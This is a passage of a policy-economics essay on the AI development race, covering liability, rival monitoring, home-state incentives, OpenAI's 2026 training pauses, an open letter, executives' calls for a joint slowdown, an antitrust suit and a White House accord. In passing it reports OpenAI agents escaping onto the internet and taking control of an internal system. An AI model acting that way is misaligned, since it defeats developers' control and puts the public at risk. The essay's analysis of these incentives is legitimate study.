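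The two-firm example suggests that the plan would add little to a firm's incentive to slow its rival. Suppose Firm C had to pay up to $40 billion of whatever Firm A could not. Firm A's rushing would then add $0.4 billion to Firm C's expected bill. But that rushing already costs Firm C $25 billion by lowering its chance of winning, so Firm C has a strong reason to want Firm A to slow down. It lacks a way to monitor Firm A and the power to stop it. Friedman's agreements, audits and joint insurer might supply both, and would probably do more than the extra liability.

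Wanting a rival to be slow is different from wanting it to be safe. Say both firms are rushing, and Firm C invents a tool that would remove Firm A's 2 points of extra risk without slowing it down. Sharing the tool would save Firm C $0.4 billion in shared liability. But if a disaster ruined Firm A, Firm C would be certain to win the prize, and keeping the tool to itself is worth

0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $1 billion

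on that account. Firm C keeps the tool. The answer reverses if a disaster at Firm A would lead governments to shut down the whole industry, because Firm C would then lose its own chance of the prize and would want to share the tool even with no law at all. Mutual monitoring therefore depends heavily on whether developers expect a disaster to sink one company or all of them.

Firm C would also gain from accusing Firm A falsely, so a regulator would have to treat rivals' reports with some suspicion.

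### Home states and their own firms

A home state's interest depends on where the rival is. If Firms A and C are both in State X, the state gains nothing from one beating the other, and it suffers part of any disaster. It has good reason to slow both. If Firm C is in a competing state, Firm A's rushing is worth $25 billion to State X, or more if State X also wants the military advantage. If a tenth of a $300 billion loss fell at home, the extra risk would cost State X

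0.02 × $30 billion = $0.6 billion.

Such a state would be reluctant to help foreign victims obtain Firm A's logs or enforce judgments against it. States have protected their own people and institutions even without a race. The United States refused to extradite Union Carbide's chairman after the Bhopal disaster, and China withheld laboratory records after the outbreak in Wuhan. A race for leadership in AI would give states more reason to do this.

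### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice since its agents entered Hugging Face. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the company would pause some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had again reached the internet.

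A short pause costs a developer little, although a simple reading of the race models suggests that no developer should stop alone. In Gan's model, each month of delay cuts a lab's odds against each rival by about 7%. If the two pauses set OpenAI back by a full 25 days, and it was level with two rivals, its chance of winning would fall by about 1.4 percentage points. With a $100 billion prize, that is an expected loss of $1.4 billion. The true cost was probably lower, since the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. A company could easily judge that another public escape would cost it more than that in lost customers alone.

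The timing of OpenAI's pause fits fear of blame. OpenAI soon resumed testing in late June and early July, when only it knew that its agents had taken control of an internal system. It paused after it had been publicly named and 15 state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. But OpenAI also learned during those weeks how far its agents had gone, which might have led even a company with no fear of lawsuits to stop. The dates therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

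The September pause is slightly better evidence of concern about safety itself, because OpenAI disclosed the new escape on its own. But the company was already under investigation in several states, so hiding anything would have been very risky. The clearest evidence would be a pause after an incident that no outsider could trace, but the public would probably never hear of it.

### The open letter and the executives' calls

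On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, employees of several AI companies published an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatories at more than 1,300 by September. Fear of liability explains little about the letter, because employees do not pay their company's damages. The letter is better evidence of the race itself. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is an insider description of Firm A's problem.

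On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed publicly the same day.

Expected damages give executives only a weak reason to say this. In the two-firm example, a joint slowdown saves each firm $0.4 billion, which is trivial compared with the prize. Believing that the technology might destroy everything, including their companies, gives them a much stronger reason. Gan's labs benefit from a common limit because it makes them far more likely to survive. Critics suggest another motive, which is that government limits would protect the leading firms and their profits from newcomers.

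Blame may still have played a part, since a standard that all its rivals had agreed on would give a developer a better defence in a negligence case than one it had set itself. Nobody has shown that the executives considered this.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying users in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers say that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which reduces the value of what customers pay for. Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to compete less.

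Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to asking the government for rules or an exemption, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Huamani quotes their objection to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability."

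Their legal case is weak because four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Their economic argument is weaker. They think a competitive market produces responsible behaviour, but Firm A and Firm C are individually accountable, and both rush. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace of a common limit while the other two stay free to choose their own pace, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%. If the limit applied to all three, it would fall to 6%.

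The suit still matters because it adds a kind of blame that discourages developers from slowing down together. Liability for causing a catastrophe is remote and uncertain, while talking to competitors about slowing down has already led to a lawsuit. Gan points out that the Justice Department judges some joint research and standard-setting by weighing benefits against harms, and thinks that agreements on safety standards or the pace of research should be treated differently from agreements on prices. That gives developers some protection, but it doesn't guarantee that a court would approve a joint slowdown.

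The American government could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies obeying a law need no agreement with one another. Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he instead agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan, it commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings on safety standards. It is voluntary, contains no penalties and does not limit speed. Several leading developers had already voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
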